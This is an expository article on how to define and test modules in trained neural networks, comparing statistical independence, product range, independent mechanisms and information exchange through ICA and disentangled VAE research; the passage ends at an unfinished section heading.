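# Statistical independence and information exchange between modules in trained neural networks

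## What a module is, and four ways in which modules can be separate

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the numbers in those steps, and no programmer decides which part of the network does what. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, therefore have to look for the parts after training. They hope to find modules, which are parts that each do one job, such as controlling hair colour in an image generator or closing brackets in a language model.

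A part that does one job must be separate from the rest in some sense, but researchers have meant different things by "separate". Some require the activity of two modules to be statistically independent. Others allow modules to be correlated, or even to exchange information, as long as someone can change one without disrupting how the other works.

### Layers, activations and candidate modules

An image network receives each picture as a list of numbers. Its first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. If we leave out a constant term, the layer computes h₁ = σ(W₁x), where x is the picture, W₁ is the table of weights and σ is the nonlinear rule. The entries of h₁ are the layer's activations, one for each unit (or neuron). Each later layer does the same to the activations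 of the layer before it, until the last produces the output. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations differ from picture to picture. Language models have more elaborate layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as adding their results to a running total that later layers take as input.

Researchers have treated four kinds of thing in a trained neural network as candidate modules. One is the latent factor. An image generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture, and its designers hope that each number will control one property, such as pose.

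A module can also be a group of units. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) worked with groups of channels. A channel is the set of units that apply the same filter at every position in the image.

A module can also be a subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations. For example, a layer might have two units with activations d + s and d − s, where d is the number of ducks in the picture and s is the number of shadows. Neither activation equals the number of ducks, but half their sum is d and half their difference is s, so the layer has a duck direction and a shadow direction, both diagonal to its units. Real networks show the same kind of mixing. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. According to *Neural networks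 are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), this is compatible with modules that are merely "rotated off the coordinate axes".

The last candidate is a learned transformation, which is a piece of the weights rather than of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into sums of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the split so that, for any input, removing any combination of the pieces it does not need barely changes the output. The method assumes that a network does not use all its machinery on every input, because, as they point out, a network that did would have no separable parts to find.

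### Ducks and shadows

A network might be trained to output two numbers for each picture, the number of ducks and the number of shadows, using pictures in which ducks cast many of the shadows. Suppose training produced two tracks of computation with no connection between them, one for ducks and one for shadows. These tracks would clearly count as two modules, but their activity would still be correlated because pictures with more ducks would tend to have more shadows.

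To see by how much, reduce each count to yes or no. Let D = 1 when the duck track finds at least one duck, and S = 1 when the shadow track finds at least one shadow. Say that 40% of the pictures have both, 40% have neither, 10% have ducks under a cloudy sky and 10% have only the shadows of trees. The mutual information of two variables, the number of bits they share, is

I(D;S) = Σ P(d,s) log₂ [ P(d,s) / (P(d)P(s)) ],

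with the sum running over all combinations of values. Ducks appear in half the pictures and shadows in half, so P(d)P(s) is 0.25 for every combination. The sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. The most that two yes-or-no variables can share is 1 bit, and independent ones share none.

The 0.28 bits depend on both the network and the pictures. The same network with the same weights would give zero on a collection in which half the ducks sat in shade and half the duckless scenes had shadows. Mutual information also has no direction. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a laptop and a laptop bag. Learning that a customer bought either one reduces the uncertainty about the other by the same amount, even though owning the laptop is the reason for buying the bag.

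The tracks never touch, but they are correlated because they have a common cause, the picture, which feeds both. The general principle, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is that if two variables are statistically dependent, some third variable influences both and explains the dependence, so that the two become independent once its value is fixed. The third variable may be one of the two, in which case that one causes the other. Schölkopf and colleagues add that these cases cannot be told apart by observing the two variables without further assumptions.

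An intervention can distinguish a causal effect from a correlation produced by a shared cause. It sets a variable to a chosen value, written do(D = 1), and lets the rest of the system run as usual. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. One causes the trait and the other only shares a cause with it, so switching off the first lowers the trait, while switching off the second has no effect on it. In the duck network, the duck track is like the second gene. Among pictures where it finds a duck, the shadow track finds a shadow 80% of the time (P(S = 1 | D = 1) = 0.8). If a researcher forces the duck track to 1 on every picture, the shadow track finds a shadow only at its ordinary rate of 50% (P(S = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.5).

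A counterfactual run is narrower still, because it concerns what would have happened in a single case. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use the rule Y = 3X + U, where U is unobserved noise. Having seen X = 2 and Y = 6.5, one can infer that U was 0.5, and so that Y would have been 3.5 had X been 1. No experiment can test such a statement about a patient who took one treatment rather than another, since nobody can go back. A researcher can test it in a network, where the input takes the place of the noise, by running the same picture again with one internal variable changed.

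### Four kinds of separation

Statistical independence places the strictest demand on the data. It requires P(d,s) = P(d)P(s), which means that knowing one module's value does not change the probabilities of the other's values. The values of the two unconnected tracks are not independent over the data. Besserve and colleagues consider the demand too restrictive because properties such as skin colour and hair colour have common causes, and a good model of faces should reproduce the correlation.

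A product range is a weaker condition than independence, which implies it. It requires only that every value of one variable occur with every value of the other, however rarely. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, illustrate it with photographs of animals in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is still possible. The duck pictures have a product range because all four combinations occur. If every duck in the collection cast a shadow, "duck, no shadow" would be missing, and there would be no product range even though the network was the same. Besserve and colleagues nevertheless base their definition of a module on this condition, and probe for it in image generators by giving a group of channels the values it had on another image (an activation swap).

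The principle of independent mechanisms comes from the study of causality and concerns the rules that relate variables rather than the variables' values. Schölkopf and colleagues state that the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that do not influence or inform each other. Each module is a mechanism, meaning the way a variable depends on its direct causes, P(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ). Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them, but the way altitude affects temperature is nearly the same in both. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, but the mechanisms that produce them are still independent.

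The principle requires that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one gives no information about another. Schölkopf and colleagues make the second requirement precise in terms of compression, so that a joint description of two independent mechanisms is no shorter than their separate descriptions combined. A duck counter and a shadow counter with identical weights would fail this requirement, even if someone could alter each without affecting the other. Interventions test only the first requirement, which matters most to someone about to edit a network, because they need to know whether one part can change while the others work as before. This is possible when the two counters run on unconnected tracks. If both tracks start from the same early units, which detect dark patches, retuning those units to correct the duck count would also disturb the shadow count,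 although neither count feeds into the other.

The last way concerns exchange, where one module uses another's output. For example, a different network might be trained on pictures in which every duck casts exactly one shadow. Its shadow module gets the number of ducks, d, from the duck module, counts the other shadows, r, itself, and outputs s = d + r. For a picture with two ducks and three shadows, r is 1. If we run the network on the same picture but set d to 4, the shadow module outputs 5, whereas it would still output 3 if the two modules were unconnected.

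Modules can exchange information without violating the principle of independent mechanisms. If someone rebuilt the duck module from scratch, the shadow module would receive different input but would still add d and r. Besserve and colleagues explain in a footnote that the independence between mechanisms is not statistical, and that the quantities the mechanisms transform do influence each other.

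Modules can exchange information without their reports being correlated. If the modules still follow the rule s = d + r but report only whether a count is odd, the number of shadows is odd when exactly one of d and r is odd. If d and r are each odd on half the pictures, independently of one another, then the oddness of d and the oddness of s share zero bits, though the network uses the first to compute the second. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses this exclusive-or rule as an objection to several proposed measures of causal strength. Forcing d to be odd on every picture does not reveal the influence either, since the shadow count is still odd half the time. The influence appears only when r stays fixed, as in a counterfactual run on one picture. A proposed measure of exchange in bits builds on such runs.

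The same case shows why two-variable measures are not enough for larger sets of modules. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), is its uncertainty in bits, 1 for a fair coin. Total correlation extends mutual information to many variables:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Total correlation is zero only if all the variables are jointly independent. For the oddness of d, r and s, every pair has zero mutual information, but the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because any two of them determine the third.

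| Network and pictures | Statistically independent | Product range | Independent mechanisms | No exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected tracks, some ducks without shadows | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Unconnected tracks, every duck casts a shadow | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tracks that share early units, some ducks without shadows | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shadow module adds the duck count | no | no | yes | no |
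| The same, reporting only odd or even | yes | yes | yes | no |

In real networks, the answers will seldom be so clear, least of all about exchange. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, allowed for degrees of separation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), an essay about organisms, firms and other layered systems. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms and, inside each room, cubicles with flimsy partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, then after a few hours the cubicles within a room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is nearly uniform. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it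 depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough. A table of the heat flows between cubicles has large entries in blocks along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Much of the later work on modules in networks looks for a similar pattern, with strong interaction within groups and little between them.

### What depends on the choice

What a researcher can safely do with a module depends on which kind of separation holds. Correlation is most likely to mislead when the researcher is reading what a module represents. This is often done with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A probe on the unconnected shadow track could predict "duck" whenever there is a shadow and be right on 80% of the pictures, and a careless researcher would wrongly conclude that the shadow track represents ducks.

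The effect of removing a module depends on whether the modules exchange information or share parts. Deleting the duck module doesn't affect the shadow count if the tracks are unconnected, but it ruins the count if the shadow module adds d to its own tally. The effect also depends on where we draw the border between modules. In the layer whose units hold d + s and d − s, a picture with four ducks and two shadows gives activations of 6 and 2. Setting the first unit to zero gives a reading of one duck and minus one shadow, so both counts are wrong. Removing the duck direction instead leaves activations of 2 and −2, which still give the correct shadow count of 2.

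Editing is the most demanding use of modules. Bushnaq and colleagues want decompositions that allow precise, predictable changes to a model's parameters, and as a proof of concept they manually edited a part of their model involved in predicting emotions. Correlational scores do not show whether a candidate module allows such changes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested features from language models by steering, which means shifting the activations along a feature's direction and observing which concepts change. Steering changed the intended concept, but it also significantly changed others that should have stayed the same.

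## Testing whether latent factors are statistically independent

Statistical independence is the easiest kind of separation to test, because a researcher needs only a record of the candidate modules' values on many inputs, without labels or interventions. There is also a good argument for testing it. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, imagine a simulator that chooses shape, colour and size independently, so it can draw a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. A network with one latent factor per property would have independent factors, while many ways of blending the properties would make the factors dependent. If independence ruled out every blend, a researcher could discover the properties by searching for independent factors, without knowing the properties in advance. Researchers call this goal disentanglement, meaning that each latent factor varies with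 one property of the data and not with the others.

### Recovering sources from linear mixtures

The argument works when the data are linear mixtures. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that we observe x = Az, where z is a vector of independent sources and A is an unknown, invertible matrix of mixing weights. The aim is to recover the sources from x alone.

In this version of the example, ducks and shadows are independent, and the layer's two units hold d + s and d − s. Each of d and s is +1 when the thing is present and −1 when it is absent, with equal probability. The pair of activations is then (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) or (−2, 0), each a quarter of the time. The units are uncorrelated, since their product is always zero, but they are not independent, since one of them is zero exactly when the other isn't. Each unit has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has 2, so the units share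 1 bit of information, whereas d and s share none. Testing for independence therefore identifies the right pair of directions here, although testing for correlation cannot.

ICA can find these directions by using the fact that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian (the bell curve) than its parts are. One measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is its average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, −2 for d or s, and −1 for their rescaled sum. For a direction at an angle θ from the duck direction, it is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is furthest from zero at the duck and shadow directions, so a search for the least Gaussian directions finds both.

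The method fails if the sources are Gaussian. The density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation leaves it unchanged. Every pair of perpendicular directions is therefore independent, and the true pair cannot be identified from the data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof that this is the only obstacle. After the data are rescaled, A can be treated as a rotation. If the rotated sources are still independent, the mixed second derivatives of their joint log-density must vanish, which means that AᵀDA is diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of the curvatures of the sources' log-densities. When these curvatures differ, only a reordering or a change of sign satisfies the condition. A Gaussian's log-density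 has the same curvature everywhere, so with Gaussian sources every rotation satisfies it. The theorem still holds with one Gaussian source. It leaves the order, sign and scale of the sources undetermined, but these don't matter for finding modules.

### Training networks to have independent factors

Photographs are not linear mixtures of their properties. Moving a duck to the left doesn't add a fixed pattern to the pixels. Researchers have therefore carried the idea over to the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture x into a mean and a variance for each latent factor, a random draw from these Gaussians gives the code z, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from z. Higgins and colleagues train the pair to maximise

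E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the picture. The second is a penalty that is larger when q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for one picture, is further from the prior p(z), a fixed set of independent standard Gaussians. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), measures this difference as the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, and is zero only when q and p are the same. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and larger in a β-VAE.

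It isn't obvious why this penalty should favour independence, since it applies to one picture at a time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that its average over the data splits into three parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Here, q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole collection, and I(x; z) is the information the code carries about the picture. The middle term is the total correlation of the latent factors, and the sum measures how far each factor's distribution is from the prior. Raising β increases the penalty on all three terms, including the information the decoder needs, which is why β-VAEs often produce blurry pictures. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced FactorVAE, which keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts only γ times the total correlation. Chen and colleagues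 independently arrived at an equivalent objective.

Total correlation is hard to calculate because q(z) is a mixture of as many Gaussians as there are pictures. To estimate it, Kim and Mnih shuffle the values of each latent factor separately within a batch of codes, which destroys any dependence between factors but preserves each factor's own distribution. They then train a classifier to output the probability D that a code is real rather than shuffled, and average log(D/(1 − D)) over the real codes. For the units d + s and d − s, each of the four real combinations, such as (2, 0), makes up a quarter of the real pairs and an eighth of the shuffled ones. A perfect classifier would therefore output 2/3 for each real pair, which gives the correct answer of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A classifier too weak to learn the pattern would give a lower estimate. Chen and colleagues avoid the extra classifier by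 estimating q(z) from a weighted batch, but their method has a known bias.

Fitting a Gaussian to the codes and calculating its total correlation takes less computation. For two variables with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. This method uses only correlations, so it gives zero for d + s and d − s.

Higgins and colleagues tested their method on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, with every combination of shape, position, size and rotation. They held one property fixed across pairs of images, let the others vary, and used a linear classifier to identify from the codes which property they had fixed. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time with a β-VAE, against 61.6% with an ordinary VAE. With linear ICA on the pixels it was right 42.0% of the time, less than with the raw pixels (45.8%). They concluded that independent factors are not necessarily disentangled,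 because ICA's independent directions generally do not line up with the properties that generated the images.

The disentanglement score was flawed, since a β-VAE that Kim and Mnih trained scored 100% while ignoring rotation. The classifier could identify rotation as the fixed property whenever all the others varied. Kim and Mnih also point out that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement in this setting. If the encoder outputs the prior for every picture, the total correlation is exactly zero, but the code contains no information about the picture. Judging modules by total correlation therefore requires a separate check that they carry information.

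### Independent factors that mix everything

Independence can also fail as a guide when the code preserves all the information. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many sets of independent components. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the basic construction to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952.

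For example, the altitudes and temperatures of weather stations are strongly correlated, but we can turn them into two independent variables without losing information. Suppose we replace each station's temperature with its rank among stations at the same altitude, so that 0.9 means "warmer than 90% of stations this high". The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every altitude, so rank is independent of altitude, and the two together still determine the temperature. We could equally have kept temperature and ranked the altitudes, or started with any combination of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence is the only criterion. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction gives independent components even if the true sources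 were dependent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at VAEs. Suppose a model has two latent factors, z₁ and z₂, which are independent standard Gaussians, and each controls one property. Define new factors by a rotation of 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

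The rotated factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. But if z₁ rises by 1, both u₁ and u₂ rise by 0.71, so neither new factor controls a single property. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which model generated them, and a code that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the other.

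Non-Gaussian sources solved this problem for linear ICA, but they don't help here, because a flexible decoder can undo more than rotations. Locatello and colleagues extend the proof to any independent factors with a density. They replace each factor by its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and convert that to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian. Then they rotate the Gaussians and reverse the first two steps. For example, if the factors are already uniform, the pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), which a 45-degree rotation takes to (0.91, 0.91), and this converts back to (0.82, 0.82). The pair (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. Lowering only the first original factor from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore changes both new factors, which are still uniform and independent. Infinitely many rotations mix the factors in this way.

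With labels, the two models are easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap, which takes the two latent factors that share the most information with a property, subtracts the smaller amount of shared information from the larger, and divides the result by the property's entropy. In the rotated model, u₁ and u₂ each share 0.5 bits with z₁, so the gap is zero. Total correlation is zero for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them.

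The theorem is compatible with VAEs sometimes finding the right factors. Locatello and colleagues take it to mean that any success must come from inductive biases, which are features of the network, the training or the data that favour some solutions over others. Experiments are needed to find out how often these biases are enough.

### What happened in 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained six methods designed to learn independent factors, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven collections of simple images whose properties varied independently. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 models. All the models had ten latent factors and the same architecture. The researchers then measured disentanglement with six scores that rely on the images' true properties.

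The penalties reduced dependence, but not always in the variables that researchers later use. A VAE draws its code at random around the encoder's means, and most people who analyse the code use the means. As the penalty rose, the total correlation of the random draws generally fell, but that of the means generally rose, except with a method that penalises correlation between the means directly. Noise can produce such a gap. If two means have a correlation of 0.8 but each accounts for only a fifth of the variance of its draw, the draws have a correlation of 0.16. By the Gaussian formula, the mutual information is 0.74 bits between the means and 0.02 bits between the draws.

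The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a run with a bad setting could score higher than a run with a good one, depending on their seeds.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores, which need labels, with quantities that don't, including total correlation, and found no pattern clear enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues had reported a strong relation between total correlation and disentanglement, but they plotted averages for each value of β. Such averages can show that a setting tends to help, but not whether a particular network is disentangled, which is what someone judging its modules needs to know.

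Reusing settings chosen on labelled data also helped little. Locatello and colleagues chose the best setting on one dataset and checked how often it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. The figure was 80.7% with a new seed but the same score and dataset, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when the score also differed. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also stresses that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

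These results come from small, artificial images, and the researchers fixed the range of settings in advance, so a particular method might have done better with more tuning. But the properties in these images were independent, which is the most favourable case for the independence account.

### When the properties are correlated

Latent factors are not statistically independent in most real data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of foot length and body height. Taller people tend to have longer feet, but we can imagine one changing without the other, and would like a model to represent them separately.

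If a model with an independent prior had one latent factor for height and another for foot length, it would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur, because height and foot length are correlated. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the prior is independent and the true properties are not, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its latent factors are entangled, meaning that they mix the properties. The proof assumes that some smooth, reversible map turns the distribution of the properties into the prior.

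Suppose height and foot length, in standard units, are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated and, because they are jointly Gaussian, independent. After rescaling, they match the prior exactly, so the model can fit the data with one factor for overall size and another for how long the feet are relative to height. If it kept height and foot length as separate factors, its score on the training objective would be worse by at least their mutual information, 0.74 bits per picture. In Locatello's theorem, the right factors and a mixture of them score equally well, whereas here the mixture scores better.

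To see whether this happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues sampled images from collections with known properties so that two properties, c₁ and c₂, were correlated. They drew each pair of values with probability proportional to exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²), where α matches the two scales and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They trained the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with 180 models for each combination of collection and σ. To measure entanglement, they linked each latent factor to the properties it helps to predict, then removed links weaker than a gradually rising threshold. The score for a pair of properties is the threshold at which shared latent factors no longer connect them, so a higher score means more entanglement.

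| Images and pair of properties | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3D scenes: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Flat shapes: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Flat shapes: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm: two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
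| Robot arm: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Entanglement increased with correlation in all three collections, but the effect was large only in the 3D scenes. There, models trained on strongly correlated data typically had one latent factor that followed the joint trend in size and angle and another that followed departures from it, as in the height example. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all the properties, did not reveal the problem.

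Träuble and colleagues found that one of the entangled models could still reconstruct scenes with large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with essentially zero probability in its training data. The codes for the new scenes extended the grid formed by the old ones, so the model had kept enough structure to treat size and angle as separable, even though neither had its own latent factor.

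A few labels can remove much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used linear regression to predict the true properties from the two entangled latent factors, then replaced the factors with the predictions. For the 3D scenes with σ = 0.2, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15, still about twice the level of the other pairs. With σ = 0.4, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to normal. Linear regression failed in some cases, such as when a property had no natural order (as with colour) or when the mixture was not confined to two latent factors.

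Weaker information worked even better when it was available during training. Träuble and colleagues trained a β-VAE on pairs of images that differed in a single property, without labelling which one. The method compares the two codes, estimates which latent factors have not changed, and forces those to have the same values in both. The resulting models were often perfectly disentangled by one standard score, even when the correlation was strong. The pairs followed the correlation, so they never included tall people with tiny feet. The improvement came from pairs in which one property changed while the others stayed the same. Neighbouring frames of a video may provide such pairs, but they may be impossible to obtain for a property like a person's sex.

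These results reverse the usual reading of the test when two properties are correlated in the data, because a perfect independence score is then evidence that the modules mix them. One response, taken by Roth and colleagues, is to require only a product range, meaning that every combination of the factors' individual values can occur. Another is to keep the independence requirement and add what it lacks.

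### What has to be added to independence

Defenders of the independence account accept the theorem. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) treats it as well known that independence and a deterministic mixing function guarantee nothing meaningful by themselves. The defenders reply that independence can still identify the factors when combined with further assumptions. According to Hyvärinen's list of *Publications*, he and Pajunen proposed such a combination in 1999, by strongly restricting the nonlinearity.

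Many methods add an auxiliary variable, which is observed alongside the data and changes how the factors are distributed, such as the time of day, the country or the patient a recording comes from. The factors must be independent within each condition the variable defines, while the mixing function stays the same across conditions. A false solution whose factors happen to look independent in one condition will then usually show dependence in another.

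Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the proof. Write gᵢ(x) for the function that recovers factor i from the data. In condition τ, the log-density of the data is

log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(gᵢ(x)) + λ_τᵢ qᵢ(gᵢ(x))] + log |det J(x)|,

where only the numbers λ depend on the condition. J is the Jacobian of the recovery function, a table of how much each recovered factor changes with each observed variable. Now subtract the same equation for a reference condition. The terms in b and J, which do not depend on the condition, drop out, leaving a weighted sum of the functions qᵢ(gᵢ(x)). If two different models both fit the data, their weighted sums must agree in every condition. With enough conditions, and enough variation between them, it follows that the functions in one model are a linear mixture of those in the other. Linear ICA can undo a linear mixture. The nonlinear problem has become the solvable one,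 although in the simplest models this recovers only the square of each factor.

Time can play a similar role. If each source depends on its own past, the sources must be independent of one another at any delay as well as at the same moment, which adds many conditions that can rule out false solutions. These theorems assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) examines how much data is needed when auxiliary variables are available.

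Other researchers restrict the mixing function and need no auxiliary variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that independent sources can be identified, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, under assumptions about the mixing alone, such as forms of sparsity. Sparsity helps because a factor that blends two sources affects more of the observed variables than either source does. For example, if ducks affect one set of pixels and shadows another, a factor that blends them affects both sets.

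Another restriction requires the factors to change the image in perpendicular directions. Suppose a small change in one factor moves the pixels by 3 units, and the same change in another moves them by 1 unit at right angles to the first. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, their effects have an inner product of (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so they are no longer perpendicular and we can detect the mixture. If both factors had moved the pixels by the same amount, the inner product would still be zero, and we could detect the rotation only if the factors had a non-Gaussian distribution. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It shows that an orthogonality condition on the Jacobian reduces the nonlinear problem to linear ICA, so independent factors are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. This may help explain why VAEs often succeed on synthetic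 images, since they tend to favour locally perpendicular effects even without an explicit constraint.

Such conditions can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that when there are as many observed variables as factors, a fully orthogonal Jacobian forces the mixing function to be linear apart from a constant shift, which leaves no nonlinear problem to solve. Recent work looks for milder conditions. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) takes a geometric approach to nonlinear mixtures, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes a principle about mechanisms.

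Interventions offer a third solution, because each intervention creates a new condition and can serve as an auxiliary variable. The weather stations show why this helps. Ranking temperatures within each altitude and ranking altitudes within each temperature both gave independent pairs, and we could not choose between them using data from one country. Suppose we work out both ranking rules in Austria and apply them in Switzerland, where the spread of altitudes is different but altitude affects temperature in the same way. The temperature ranks will still be independent of altitude, but the altitude ranks will generally not be independent of temperature, because how high a station at 5 °C is likely to be depends on how many high stations the country has.

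Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a method for finding which of two observed variables causes the other. It assumes x₁ = f₁(e₁) and x₂ = f₂(x₁, e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are independent disturbances whose distributions vary between conditions. The method uses this variation to recover the disturbances by nonlinear ICA, then tests each observed variable for independence from each disturbance. The cause is independent of one disturbance, while the effect depends on both. In the network whose shadow module computes s = d + r, the duck count would be independent of r, and the shadow count would depend on both d and r. Only what each part contributes on its own has to be independent, so the parts themselves can be correlated and pass information to each other.

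Hyvärinen and colleagues discuss a model that relaxes the requirement further by letting the latent factors depend on one another, provided the dependence stays the same across conditions.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data arose. A low total correlation does not confirm those assumptions, since the false solutions have it too. The guarantees also mostly concern the latent factors of a model fitted to data. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that the guarantee extends to the intermediate layers of some architectures, but they leave convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, as an open problem. Researchers who look for independent subspaces inside language models study networks that were not trained to satisfy any of these conditions.

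## Checking which combinations of values occur together

Correlated properties cannot give statistically independent modules, but they can still have a product range, in which every combination of values occurs.

Two collections of pictures show how this requirement differs from independence. Ducks and shadows often appear together in the first collection, with the probabilities used earlier, but never appear together in the second.

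| Pictures | Neither | Only ducks | Only shadows | Both | Mutual information | Product range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often together | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.278 bits | yes |
| Never together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.252 bits | no |

In the never-together pictures, each track detects its object a third of the time, so its entropy is 0.9183 bits. The three combinations that occur are equally likely, so their joint entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.5850 bits, and the tracks share 2 × 0.9183 − 1.5850 = 0.252 bits of information. The tracks share more information in the often-together pictures, but all four combinations of values occur only there, so more dependent tracks can also be more separable.

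### How a common cause affects the range

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, gave a causal reason to look at the range. They call latent factors disentangled if the factors generate the data and none of them causally affects another. A common cause C may still correlate them. Once C is fixed, the factors are independent, so the probability of a pair of values is

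P(z₁, z₂) = Σ P(c) P(z₁|c) P(z₂|c),

with the sum running over the values of C. Wang and Jordan then assume positivity, which means that each factor can take any of its values whatever the value of C. Every term in the sum is then positive, so every pair of values occurs. The common cause can make some pairs rare, but it cannot remove them.

The weather could produce either collection of pictures. Suppose half the pictures come from sunny days and half from dull ones. If ducks and shadows appear independently of each other, each in about 89% of the sunny pictures and 11% of the dull ones, we get the often-together collection. If instead ducks appear only on dull days and shadows only on sunny ones, each in two thirds of the pictures from those days, we get the never-together collection. Ducks don't affect shadows in either case, but positivity holds only in the first.

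A combination may therefore be missing because a common cause excludes it or because one factor limits the other. As an example of a limit, Wang and Jordan assume that rabbits cannot swim, so an image of a rabbit cannot have the sea as its background. Exchange between modules can also leave gaps. If a shadow module computes s = d + r, it never outputs fewer shadows than ducks. However, a full range of combinations does not prove that two modules are unconnected. In the same network, every combination occurs when the modules output only whether their counts are odd or even. Wang and Jordan accordingly use the condition to reject candidates, and acknowledge that it may not be enough to confirm them.

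In a trained network, the input fixes the value of every module, so positivity can hold only if the common cause is something coarser than the whole picture, such as the weather.

### Why mixtures leave gaps

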